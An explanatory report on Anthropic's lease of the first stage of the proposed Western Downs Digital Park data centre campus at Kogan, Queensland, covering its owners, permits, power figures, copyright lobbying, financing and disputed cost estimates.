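# Anthropic's lease at the Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland

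## What Anthropic signed and where the project stands

On 16 September 2026, Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, told the state parliament that Anthropic had signed for its first data centre in Australia. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The data centre would be in the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus of four very large buildings that Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer, wants to build on farmland at Kogan, about 250 km west of Brisbane. The campus has not been built and has no planning permission. On 27 November the Queensland government ordered the local council to delay its decision for 60 business days, so the council cannot decide before 2027, the year Anthropic hoped to start using the site.

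Crisafulli told parliament that Anthropic had "signed an historic agreement" earlier that day, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre*. Dexus, an Australian property group with an indirect stake in the project, gave a more exact account in a notice to the stock exchange, *Australian Data Centres* (2026). It disclosed that a consortium had "entered into lease documentation" with an Australian subsidiary of Anthropic for the first stage of the campus, subject to what Dexus called customary approvals. The consortium consists of Zerra DC, the investment bank Macquarie Capital and Australian Data Centres, a company majority-owned by Dexus.

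So Anthropic is a tenant, and the three members of the consortium are on the landlord's side. A report by the Australian news agency AAP, The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), described the campus as a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic, which does not match the Dexus notice. techAU's *Zerra DC announces 2.16 GW datacenter for Anthropic in Australia* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic is not putting A$32 billion, the usual estimate for the whole campus, into Queensland from the start.

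Anthropic and Zerra DC both declined to comment to Reuters, and AFP could not reach Anthropic on the day. Much of the early detail therefore comes from two people whom Reuters did not name because they were not authorised to speak to the press. Boursorama's *Anthropic signe son premier accord concernant un centre de données en Australie* carries their account in French translation.

Kogan had 355 residents at the last census, according to Mediafax's *„Oamenii vor să aibă un cuvânt de spus”*, a Romanian report that draws on The Independent. The town of Dalby lies about 37 km to the south-east. The site is a 725.5-hectare cattle feedlot block, attractive to a developer because of the power infrastructure around it. techAU lists the Braemar gas-fired power stations and their substations immediately to the south, and another power station with a solar farm to the south-west. Zerra DC plans to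 build four single-storey halls in stages over about four years. Each would have about 36,000 square metres of floor for computers, roughly the area of five football pitches.

### What a data centre is and what a megawatt measures

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the power a computer uses becomes heat, so cooling takes up a large part of the design. The electrical equipment is just as bulky. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Zerra DC wants one hall, a battery-backed power system and its own substation for the first phase at Kogan.

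Developers describe the size of a data centre mainly by its power, rather than its floor area or number of machines. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what 500 electric kettles draw when boiling together. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The IT load, the power that the computers alone can draw, matters most to a tenant. Chips change every few years, but the power supplied to the hall limits how many can run at once. The site needs more power than its IT load to cover cooling and electrical losses.

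Each of the four halls at Kogan would have an IT load of 360 MW. Australia's 163 operating data centres have a combined capacity of 1.6 GW, according to the lobby group Data Centres Australia, which Reuters cited in Boursorama's *Un État australien suspend la demande d'autorisation d'Anthropic*. One hall would equal more than a fifth of that capacity, and all four would equal nine tenths, though the comparison is rough because the group may measure capacity differently.

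An IT load is the maximum power the computers can draw, not the amount they actually use, as the Brazilian magazine Exame noted in *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026). Actual consumption depends on how many stages Zerra DC builds and how hard the servers work. A 360 MW hall running at full load for 24 hours would use 8.64 gigawatt-hours for computing alone, and half that at half load.

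### Inference and training

AI companies use their computers for training and inference. Training creates or updates a model. Thousands of chips work together, often for weeks, on an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output improves. Inference means running a finished model, as when someone sends Claude a question and the chips compute an answer. Each request takes far less computing than a training run, but requests arrive continuously and increase with the number of customers.

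Chips used for training can be wherever power is cheap, because no user is waiting for the training run to finish. Location matters more for chips used to answer users' questions, and techAU expects a Queensland site to give Australians quicker answers. That gain is real but probably modest, because a signal crosses the Pacific and returns in a fraction of a second, while a long answer can take many seconds to compute wherever the chips are.

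One of the two people who spoke to Reuters said the Kogan campus would be used for inference and not for training. Dexus did not mention this in its notice, so the claim has little support, though techAU repeated it as settled. The claim also matters politically, because Australia was debating copyright when the deal became public, and Anthropic had lobbied officials to change the law in favour of AI training. *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), AAP's story in The Queenslander that day, covered the pressure on the federal government to be careful about such changes. A campus that only runs finished models would largely avoid the dispute. But many of the chips that AI companies buy can handle both training and inference, so "inference only" is better understood as Anthropic's reported plan for the campus than as a limit imposed by its design.

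### Why an AI company rents

Anthropic long got its computing power from cloud providers, which own the buildings and the machines and charge customers to use them. That was changing by April 2026, when the trade outlet DCD found that Anthropic was advertising jobs for people to negotiate data center leases in Europe and Australia, from the first tender to the signature. BeBeez also ran DCD's article, as *Anthropic seeks data center leasing deals in Europe and Australia* (2026).

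A lease lies between buying computing time and owning a building. The landlord finds the land, applies for the permits, arranges the grid connection and pays for the construction. The tenant usually brings its own machines and pays rent for many years. This suits a company whose needs grow quickly, because it can spend its money on chips while others bear a large part of the construction risk. But the tenant gives up control of the schedule, and Anthropic cannot move in at Kogan until its landlord has the permits.

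The landlord needs the tenant just as much, because few investors will pay for such an expensive building before it has a customer. Developers therefore look for an anchor tenant, the main customer whose promise to rent gives them a predictable income to borrow against. Anthropic had agreed to play this part in a larger scheme five weeks earlier. On 10 August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that would develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long agreements, with funds of Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC as owners. Theseus is a separate venture that will look first at sites in the United States, and Macquarie Capital, the member of the Kogan consortium, is a different arm of the Macquarie group. But an anchor tenant serves the same purpose in both projects. Australian Data Centres was still looking for new partners to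 put in capital on the day that Dexus disclosed the Kogan lease.

### Four corrections to the headline

Kanchwala's article in India's Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, reported that Anthropic had leased space in a planned 2.16GW facility near Brisbane, which would open in 2027 and use renewable energy. The article condenses the Reuters report and omits some of its qualifications. The site is 250 km from Brisbane, so "near" is wrong, and the other details need some qualification.

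Anthropic signed for a first stage, which Dexus did not define. Zerra DC's plans put a single hall in the first phase, and the Russian technology site iXBT also described the lease as one for the first building (*Австралия приостановила согласование дата-центра Anthropic стоимостью A$32 млрд*, 2026). If the lease covers only that hall, Anthropic has signed for about 360 MW of IT load, a quarter of the campus. It may take more later, as techAU understood that the deal includes a path to further capacity if the project goes ahead.

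Zerra DC has applied to build four data halls of 360 MW each, for a total IT load of 1.44 GW. *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* (Craze, 2026) reported this figure on 3 September, before the deal was public. According to techAU's reading of the planning documents, the 2.16 GW in the headlines is the most that the whole site would draw from the grid with all four halls operating. Reporters still confuse the two figures. On 30 November, *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (MacroBusiness, 2026) gave the campus a peak capacity of 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls", although the IT load of those halls adds up to 1.44 GW.

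The people who spoke to Reuters expected Zerra DC to sign contracts for renewable electricity, and they named no wind or solar farm. Such a contract, called a power purchase agreement, can help pay for a new wind farm hundreds of kilometres away, but the computers would still take their power from the same grid as everyone else.

The opening date depends on permits. Crisafulli said the park would open in 2027, and Reuters's sources said the site would begin to come into service from that year, so even on the optimistic view only the first part of the campus would open in 2027. In September, techAU considered that date aggressive. The application was then a month old, and the lease still needed approval on the advice of the Foreign Investment Review Board, which examines foreign investments for the Australian treasurer. The state has since removed at least the first weeks of 2027 from the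 council's timetable.

### The dates so far

- 16 or 17 August 2026: Zerra DC lodges its development application, the request for planning permission, with Western Downs Regional Council.
- 16 September: Anthropic's Australian subsidiary signs lease documentation for the first stage, and Crisafulli announces the deal in parliament.
- 25 November: The National Environmental Protection Agency decides that the project needs no full federal environmental assessment.
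- 27 November: Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier and planning minister, directs the council not to decide the application for 60 business days.

Sources differ by only a day on the first entry. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, by a newsletter writer who signs himself Sean (2026), reports that the council received the application on 16 August, while techAU reports that Zerra DC lodged it on the 17th. The 16th was a Sunday, which may explain the difference. In the federal entry, the agency found that the campus was unlikely to do significant harm to the things that national environmental law protects, such as threatened species and listed wetlands, so the project did not need to go through the full federal process. AAP loosely reported this finding as an environmental approval. It was not planning permission, which the agency has no power to give.

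The state's direction marked a political shift. On 17 September, the day after the announcement, *Boom or bust?* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander, described the Queensland government and the council as eager to proceed and local farmers as worried that they would lose out. Ten weeks later Bleijie wanted more time to examine the effects on electricity supply and water security, among other things, and the council's mayor, Andrew Smith, backed him. Anthropic and Zerra DC also welcomed the delay, at least in public. In a joint statement published in The Queenslander on 1 December, they said they were confident of continuing to work with the state and the council, and called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure. On 4 December iXBT reported that no final decision had yet been made on the application.

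## Why Anthropic looked for computing capacity in Australia

Anthropic had been talking to Australian officials for at least ten months when it signed the Kogan lease. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, an adviser to Industry Minister Tim Ayres recalled a conversation with the company in November 2025 about a memorandum of understanding. The adviser also sent Anthropic an advance copy of the National AI Plan, which the government published on 2 December.

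Ayres and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2026. Most of it concerns research and skills rather than buildings. In the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), Anthropic agreed to technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to the use of its data on how people work with Claude to study the effects on the economy. It also promised that its Australian operations would follow the government's Expectations of data centres, released nine days earlier. In that document, the government asked AI companies to fund their own renewable electricity, use recycled or non-potable water and give local startups cheap access, according to an Australian Financial Review (AFR) article that Treasury (2026) attached to a brief for the treasurer, Jim Chalmers.

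The government gave much less, offering cooperation but no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and the memorandum has no legal effect. Ministers mainly wanted investment. Ayres and Charlton (2026) presented the memorandum in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* as a sign that Australia was "open for business" on its own terms.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had met Amodei in Delhi on 18 February. Officials suggested in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026), prepared for that meeting, asking whether Anthropic would repeat its American commitments to cover grid costs and pay for new generation. By April, Anthropic had extended to Australia its pledge to pay its share of transmission and generation costs, according to a brief for the signing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026)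 later released. The memorandum does not spell out that pledge, but in it Anthropic recognised the importance of expanding the energy supply and accepted the Expectations.

### The tender and the 5GW inquiry

Anthropic was already looking for a site when Amodei flew to Canberra. On 5 July the AFR reported, from confidential tender documents, that the company wanted a partner to build a campus of more than 1.4GW, with at least 1GW in use by the end of 2027. Developers had submitted first proposals in March, and shortlisted bidders had met Anthropic executives in Canberra in April, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026). Anthropic might also divide the work among four or five providers.

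Several headlines put the cost at up to $15 billion without saying that the figure is in US dollars. w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026) gives US$12 billion to US$15 billion in debt and equity, and The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* converts the upper figure to A$21.6 billion. Anthropic acknowledged in the tender that credit agencies rate it below investment grade, and it asked bidders to explain how they would raise the money with such a tenant. Developers find it harder to borrow against rent promised by an anchor tenant with a weak credit rating. Anthropic was also willing to share the development risk if a bidder had not yet secured a site.

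The Kogan lease probably came out of this tender, though the evidence is circumstantial. The campus's planned IT load of 1.44 GW is almost exactly what Anthropic asked for. The AFR expected a decision no sooner than six weeks after its story, and Zerra DC lodged its development application almost exactly six weeks after the story ran. But the AFR named CDC Data Centres, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, IREN and Stack among the developers that received the tender, and did not name Zerra DC. If the lease covers a single hall of 360 MW, Anthropic has secured only about a third of the gigawatt it wanted by the end of 2027, and would need further stages at Kogan or other landlords for the rest.

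After the AFR's story, Anthropic confirmed that it was discussing local infrastructure. Capital Brief noted that Anthropic was guarded, referring often to "exploring" and "early conversations" and saying little to endorse the reported scale.

On 18 March Dena Jacobs, an executive director at the state agency Infrastructure NSW, told senior public servants that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to discuss locating "up to 5GW of AI training capacity" in New South Wales. People Matters' *Anthropic’s 5GW NSW AI data centre plan puts jobs and workforce strategy* quotes her email and notes that 5GW is more than three times the capacity of all Australia's data centres. Jacobs was describing what a visitor wanted to talk about, so the figure is better read as an upper limit for discussion than as a plan. The word "training" matters more, because it shows that an official preparing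 for Amodei's visit did not think Anthropic only wanted somewhere to run finished models.

### The case for Australia, and for Queensland

Almost everyone who explains Anthropic's interest in Australia cites energy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the "potential for cost-effective renewable energy" drew the company to the country. It suggested they promote Australia to Amodei for its stability, renewable energy, land and talent. Olivia Shen, who directs the technology programme at the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, also cited plentiful land, large solar capacity and a stable democracy.

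Shen also told the broadcaster ABC that uncertain regulation and local opposition to data centres in the United States made it sensible for Anthropic to spread its computing across countries. Her centre, the USSC, published the remarks. According to Kanchwala, Reuters reported that the American and Asian markets were more congested than Australia's.

Anthropic's own reasons were more political and commercial. It announced a Sydney office on 10 March in a statement that Treasury also attached to its brief. In it, the company said that expanding its computing in Australia fitted its belief that democracies should lead in AI development. It also said that Australian businesses and agencies were asking for local capacity. By June, Anthropic ranked Australia first in the world for use of Claude, adjusted for the working-age population.

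Queensland's case rested largely on power that already existed, unlike the national pitch, which relied on renewable energy that could be built. techAU stressed the power infrastructure already beside the site, and Zerra DC called the Western Downs a surplus producer of energy in its planning documents. Crisafulli said he had used trade talks with Anthropic to promote the state's energy security, available locations and streamlined approvals. Queensland had also won the right to count coal and gas towards the power for new data centres.

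Asked about the tender in Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*, Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the data centre lobby, said that such an investment would depend on planning approvals, the speed of grid connections and "firmed" energy, meaning a supply with enough backup to run at all hours. Kogan looked strong on energy. The promise of streamlined approvals seems less reliable, because Crisafulli's own government halted the council's approval process in November.

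### Why training dropped out of the plan

In March, Jacobs wrote about training, but by September one of Reuters's sources had described Kogan as a site for inference. Copyright is the most likely explanation for the difference.

To train a model, a developer copies an enormous number of books, articles, songs and other works. Australian law has no general exception for this, so a company that trains a model in Australia usually needs a licence from the owner of each protected work. Copyright law applies country by country, so training done in the United States falls under American law, where AI companies rely on "fair use", a flexible doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The finished model can then run in Queensland without copies of the works it was trained on.

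AI companies wanted Australia to adopt a copyright exception for text and data mining. This would have let them train on Australian works without asking or paying, as Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* explains. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, raised the idea in 2025, and the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October. Singapore has an express exemption, according to Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*. Britain backed an exception with an opt-out for creators but later backed away from it.

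Anthropic kept raising copyright with the Australian government. On 4 March, while it was still negotiating the memorandum, the company asked ministers' offices for a call about "issues related to model training", and an adviser offered to discuss them during a meeting on the memorandum. Treasury officials then sent Chalmers a note, quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*, warning that Amodei would describe investment in model development and data centres as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic complained of a "long tail" of small rights holders, too many to find and pay one by one.

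The remedy the company wanted is less clear. According to The Lawyer Mag's reading of the Treasury note, Anthropic asked only for certainty about what it would owe, not for an outright exemption. But the AFR also reported that AI companies had offered to pay into a fund for creators every year, and to invest tens of billions in data centres, in return for the exception. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, The Lawyer Mag's article on that report, adds that Anthropic hoped to set up Claude's second training base in Australia and that it declined to comment on the copyright talks.

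Anthropic had claimed that American law was settled in its favour, but Treasury officials told Chalmers that it was not, citing 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright by February 2026. In Anthropic's own case, a US court found that training on lawfully acquired books did not breach copyright but that using pirated copies did, and the company agreed to pay authors US$1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Treasury wanted Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to negotiate licences with large rights holders in the meantime.

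Eighteen media and creative organisations also opposed reopening the law. In a joint statement in May, they argued that licensing deals already worked in news, music and publishing. Josephine Johnston, who runs the Copyright Agency, which represents authors, publishers and visual artists, said that a fund would make creators' rights depend on future governments and the generosity of technology companies. Michael Miller of News Corp Australasia told AI companies to negotiate directly with the owners of the content they wanted. In July, the head of the ABC said that Anthropic was in talks to pay for the broadcaster's material. Anthropic denied it, as Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content* (2026) reported.

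A deal with News Corp does not cover small rights holders such as self-published poets. This difficulty is a poor argument for free use, because a collective licence could solve it. A developer would pay one body, which would share the money among its members. Rowland's department had already consulted on a scheme of this kind.

The politics had changed by July. David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that ministers were considering a copyright exception in exchange for at least $50 billion of data centre investment and about $350 million a year for creators. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal", and the government said his account was inaccurate. In a speech on 15 July, quoted by MinterEllisonRuddWatts, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control over the price. "Anything less is theft,"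 he added. The Copyright Agency (2026) welcomed the speech. The government plans to introduce legislation in early 2027, but White & Case's *Australian AI Update* pointed out that it had not explained how artists' control would work in practice.

Two months later Anthropic signed the Kogan lease anyway. The more likely explanation seems to be that the condition applied mainly to model development, and that Anthropic went ahead with the part of its plan that did not need a change in the law. The firm refusal may also have met the condition by giving the company the clarity it had asked for.

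### What Australian users would gain

A signal takes roughly 0.12 seconds to travel through optical fibre from Sydney to California and back. That delay hardly matters for a single question, but it adds up for software agents, which may send a hundred requests in a row, each sent only after the previous answer arrives. Local chips could save such an agent about ten seconds. Groq, a chip company that sells inference, wants every user within 4,800 km of one of its data centres, according to iTWire's *AI company Groq moves into APAC with Equinix Sydney installation*, and its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, suggested serving other countries from Australia as well.

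Groq designed its Sydney installation to use 4.5 MW. One hall at Kogan would have 80 times as much power for its computers, which is hard to explain only by Australian users' demand for fast responses. Anthropic and the government wrote in their memorandum about making Australia a "trusted regional hub", so the campus may be meant partly for customers in Asia.

Location matters more to customers with data residency requirements, which keep certain information inside the country. These rules may prevent a bank or government agency from sending documents to a model in the United States. Anthropic called local capacity one of the most consistent requests it heard from Australian organisations. But it planned to meet that request first through partners that already had data centres in Australia, so these customers may not have to wait for the Kogan site.

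A server in Queensland can keep data in Australia, but the US government could still use American law to restrict the Claude model running on it. w.media reported that Australian companies temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos-tier model in June because of US export controls, and regained it on 1 July.

### The call for a slowdown

The weekend before Anthropic signed the lease, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, citing the growing risk of misuse. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. President Donald Trump dismissed people who raised such fears as negative voices exaggerating things that would not happen. *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？* ("Calling for an 'AI slowdown' while expanding computing power?"), by 李, juxtaposed Amodei's appeal with the lease.

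The Kogan lease was one of several deals Anthropic made for computing capacity. In August, it announced Theseus, its data centre venture with Macquarie and GIC. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published the article, reported a $35 billion computing agreement between Anthropic and the cloud company Lambda on 1 September, and a $13.7 billion one with Rum Group on 14 September.

Amodei's critics can fairly say that "inference only" restrains very little. Serving customers from Queensland frees chips elsewhere for training, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those attempts is inference. More computing power can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work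 longer on each problem.

In Amodei's defence, he asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities, not the sale of existing models. Even if every laboratory stopped improving its models, Anthropic would need more chips as its customers multiplied. Anthropic had also started looking for Australian capacity at least six months before he spoke, for buildings that would open in 2027 at the earliest. If one company gave up such a site on its own, the main effect would be to send its customers to competitors.

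The defence is the stronger argument about the lease itself, because renting space to run existing models does not go against the request that Reuters reported. It does not cover the 5GW of training capacity that Jacobs described in March. If Anthropic still wants that capacity, it would be much harder to reconcile with a slowdown. The amount of computing power Anthropic uses to train its next models, wherever the chips are, is a better test of Amodei's sincerity than a lease for inference.

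## The lease, the owners and the cost

Dexus, a part-owner, has given the firmest account of the Kogan deal. It reported that it holds 85% of Australian Data Centres, which holds 25% of the consortium, so Dexus's indirect share is 21.25%. Zerra DC and Macquarie Capital hold the other 75%, but Dexus did not say how it is split.

The consortium and its lenders would have to raise the money to build the campus. Anthropic is not among the owners, so the campus is not a joint venture with Zerra DC, and the A$32 billion in the headlines is not Anthropic's investment. Anthropic's own spending would probably be on rent, electricity and the chips it puts in the halls.

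Dexus's phrase "lease documentation" could mean either an agreement for lease or a full lease with conditions attached. In Australia, the tenant of an unfinished building often signs an agreement for lease, in which both sides promise to enter into the lease once the building is ready. The practical effect is similar, because in both cases Anthropic owes no rent until the landlord has premises to hand over.

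### Who the landlords are

Macquarie Capital is the arm of the Macquarie group that advises companies on deals and invests the group's own money. At Kogan it does both, since Dexus named it as a financial adviser and a member of the consortium. Since the lease, it has also bought a stake in Zerra DC, which announced the investment on 6 October, according to Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026). Zerra DC disclosed neither the price nor the size of the stake, so outsiders can work out Dexus's combined share of the campus but not Macquarie's. Among other data centre developers, Macquarie Capital is a lead investor in KevlinX, a European platform, and sold the last of its interest in the American company Prime Data Centers in the year to March 2026.

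Macquarie is also linked to Anthropic through the Theseus venture, which involves Macquarie Asset Management, the arm that invests clients' money. Macquarie announced that this arm's funds and GIC will supply most of the equity for each Theseus project, but Dexus did not name either among the owners at Kogan.

Zerra DC is responsible for the site, the design and the permits. It belongs to AGP, a Singapore investment firm that owns and operates energy, digital and real estate assets. According to AGP Group's *About us*, the firm dates from 2018, though its partners had built some of its businesses earlier. In 2023 Stonepeak, an American infrastructure investor, announced a strategic investment of up to US$650 million in AGP (Laforga, 2023, *Stonepeak Investing Up to $650M in Singapore-based AGP Sustainable Real Assets*). The full amount would cover only about 6% of the lowest published cost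 of the campus.

The developer's record is short for a project of this size. AGP Group's *Digital* lists 920 MW of data centre capacity "secured" by September 2025 across three businesses, including Zerra DC. Of the other two, one is a partnership in India that has developed a 300 MW campus in Mumbai, and the other prepares sites with power in the United States. In this industry, "secured" can include land with a promised power connection as well as finished buildings. Even if all 920 MW were in finished buildings, it would be less than two thirds of the 1,440 MW that Zerra DC wants to build at Kogan alone.

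Zerra DC, formerly AGP DC, also bought the former Ford assembly plant at Campbellfield in Melbourne. In April 2026 it applied to put six data centre buildings there (Oladimeji, 2026, *Zerra DC Submits Plans for Six-Building Data Center Campus in Melbourne, Australia*). Craze put the cost of that project at A$1.1 billion. Oladimeji reported in August that Zerra DC had obtained US$127 million from the finance company Tata Capital for a data centre in Navi Mumbai, India. The first hall at Kogan would cost about 20 times that amount, even on the lower estimate.

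Australian Data Centres has run data centres for longer, but only very small ones. New Project Media's *Dexus-backed data centre platform seeks capital partners* found two in operation, both in Canberra and neither larger than 10 MW. The 7 MW building in the suburb of Mitchell serves government and business customers. Australian Data Centres bought the other, which dates from 2009, from the American telecoms company Verizon. A single hall at Kogan would have at least 20 times the capacity of the two existing sites combined. The company also plans larger projects, including two of 200 MW each.

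### Where the owners' money would come from

Australian Data Centres was still looking for capital when the lease became public. Dexus had not decided whether to take part, and any funding would need its board's approval. One of New Project Media's sources thought Dexus might sell part of Australian Data Centres itself, while another thought it wanted investors only in individual projects.

If the first hall costs A$3.6 billion, a quarter of the lower estimate for the campus, and lenders provide 70% of the hall's cost, the owners would need roughly A$1.1 billion. The 70% is an assumption, since the consortium has published no financing plan. Australian Data Centres would owe about A$270 million of the owners' total, and Dexus about A$230 million if it paid its full share.

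Dexus could afford this, but it may not want to. Dexus's *September 2026 quarter update* (2026), released six weeks after the lease, said the group was refocusing on offices, industrial property and shops after a review of its infrastructure business. The group also wanted to buy back its own shares, and expected progress to depend partly on selling assets. In Dexus's *2026 AGM Chair and Group CEO address* (2026), given the same day, its chair, Warwick Negus, spoke of making the company more "capital efficient". Dexus might still include a data centre in the "targeted alternatives platform" that it is keeping alongside its main business. Otherwise new investors would supply most of the money and take a share in return. If they came to own half of Australian Data Centres, and the existing shareholders were diluted proportionally, Dexus's 21.25% of the consortium would shrink to about 10.6%.

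### How a lease comes before the building

A developer first spends its own money on a site, a design and a permit application, but may not buy the land at this stage. The Wambo Cattle Company still owned the feedlot at Kogan when Zerra DC's project company, WDDP Pty Ltd, lodged the application with Wambo's consent, according to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026). Developers often take an option, paying a small sum for the right to buy or lease the land later, but Zerra DC has not disclosed its arrangement with Wambo.

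The tenant signs next, but the main obligations take effect only after certain conditions, which property lawyers call "conditions precedent", are met. These commonly include planning permission, government consent to a foreign investment, a grid connection and finance for construction. If one is not met by an agreed date, one or both sides can usually withdraw. Dexus mentioned only "customary approvals", without listing them, and on 26 November Sean was still treating the conditions of Anthropic's lease as unmet.

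A signed lease lets the developer approach lenders, who compare the promised rent with the interest and repayments on the loan. Customer contracts for Australian data centres typically run for 10 to 15 years or longer, according to *Built to scale*, an article by Allens, a law firm that advises on such deals. That is long enough to repay a large part of a loan. A data hall in a paddock 250 km from Brisbane would have few other uses, so a lender to the Kogan project would rely mainly on Anthropic's ability to keep paying rent.

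A signed tenant makes borrowing possible, but the owners still have to put in a great deal of their own money. NEXTDC, an Australian developer that was also in the running for Anthropic's July tender, has been through this. It won enough customers in early 2026 to raise its contracted capacity by about 60% in three months, to 667 MW, and in May it obtained A$1.8 billion of new loans to build for them, according to CNA's *Australia's NEXTDC secures $1.3 billion senior debt to fund data center expansion* (2026). The loans are senior, so NEXTDC must repay them before its other debts. It had also just asked its shareholders for A$1.5 billion, and by September it wanted another A$1.1 billion from investors. Hersh Oberoi, an analyst at Balfour Capital, explained in CNA's *Australian data centre operator NEXTDC to raise $795 million for AI infrastructure* (2026) that contracted capacity requires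 heavy investment before it earns anything.

Lenders usually release a construction loan in instalments, and only after the developer has met the loan's conditions. The main building work can then start. Handover takes place when the hall has power and cooling and has passed its tests. The tenant installs its machines around this time, and begins to pay rent at handover or on a fixed date soon afterwards. On a campus with several stages, income from the first hall can help the landlord borrow for the second.

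### Who would lose if the permits failed

The consortium would probably bear most of the loss if the council or the state refused permission. It would have paid for engineers, planners, lawyers and grid studies without getting a building or any rent in return. Lenders would lose little, because they seldom release construction money before a project has its permits. Anthropic would mainly lose time, because it would have to find the capacity elsewhere and buildings take years to finish.

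The lease may also require Anthropic to refund some of the consortium's early spending after a refusal. Anthropic had been willing to share development risk in the July tender and could have made the consortium a similar promise, but the signed terms on this point are secret.

During construction, the consortium would be the first to bear the cost of a late or over-budget hall. Allens warns that data centre developers cannot pass all of the construction risk to their contractors and have little bargaining power against the largest customers. After handover, the risk is that the tenant stops paying. Anthropic's credit was below investment grade at the time of the tender, and the company that signed for Kogan is its Australian subsidiary, which may own very little. A parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a landlord in this position would normally ask the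 American parent, or a bank, to guarantee the rent. Dexus mentioned no guarantee, though for a lender it may be the most important clause in the lease.

Dexus also left out the rent, the length of the lease and the number of megawatts. The date on which either side may withdraw is not public either, and it matters more since the state intervened in November. A 60-day delay would make little difference if the parties have until 2028 to obtain the permits, but if the deadline is in early 2027, Anthropic might be able to withdraw or ask for better terms.

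The later stages are just as uncertain. The path to more capacity that techAU reported could be an option, a right of first refusal or merely an expectation of further talks. An option would require the consortium to keep the next hall for Anthropic, which could take it on agreed terms. If the option covered all three remaining halls, Anthropic would control the future of the campus while paying for a quarter of it. Under a right of first refusal, the consortium could look for other tenants, and Anthropic could only match their offers.

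### Two prices for one campus

Reporters have given the cost of the campus as A$14.5 billion and as A$31.9 billion. The lower figure, whose origin is clearer, comes from the economic assessment that accompanied the development application. It covers construction before goods and services tax (GST), and adding the 10% tax brings it to about A$16 billion. Craze attributed the higher figure to the plans as well, but gave no breakdown. Divided by 1,440 MW, the two reported figures come to about A$10 million and A$22 million per megawatt.

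No published breakdown explains the A$17.4 billion gap between the two figures, and sources that repeat the larger one disagree on what it measures. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* calls it the "reported value at full build-out". Data Center Map's *Western Downs Digital Park* describes it as an investment of more than A$31 billion, and Oladimeji treated it as a cost. A finished building with a reliable tenant can sell for far more than it cost to build, because the buyer is also paying for years of rent.

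Tax accounts for only A$1.45 billion of the gap, and a larger campus would not close it either. One engineering report in the application allows for six halls instead of four, but at the same cost per hall, six would cost A$21.75 billion, or about A$24 billion with tax. Computers are a more plausible explanation, since the tenant's machines would not normally count as construction. But A$17.4 billion was about US$12.6 billion at September's exchange rate, and by the usual industry estimates, enough AI chips to use 1.44 GW would cost several times that. The A$17.4 billion might cover the electrical and network equipment, or chips for part of the campus.

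A$31.9 billion is exactly 2.2 times the A$14.5 billion construction cost, or twice that cost with 10% GST added. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have derived the larger figure from the smaller one, perhaps by allowing an equal amount for equipment or by counting the same spending twice. Until Zerra DC publishes a breakdown, the A$31.9 billion figure is a poor basis for any argument about how much money would reach Queensland.

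Costs elsewhere give some idea of which figure is closer to the cost of the buildings. Allens, citing the bank Morgan Stanley, puts the cost of an Australian data centre for AI at A$15 million to A$20 million per megawatt. The expected cost per megawatt is lower in Hawesville, Kentucky, where the developer TeraWulf is building a 401 MW data centre for Anthropic on an old aluminium smelter site. TeraWulf expects to invest US$3 billion to US$4 billion there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026). The table applies each rate to Kogan, converting at A$1.38 to the US dollar.

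| Basis | Source | Per MW | Four halls (1,440 MW) | One hall (360 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic assessment, before GST | w.media | A$10.1m | A$14.5bn | A$3.6bn |
| TeraWulf's budget in Kentucky | SiliconANGLE | A$10.3m–13.8m | A$14.9bn–19.9bn | A$3.7bn–5.0bn |
| Typical Australian AI data centre | Allens | A$15m–20m | A$21.6bn–28.8bn | A$5.4bn–7.2bn |
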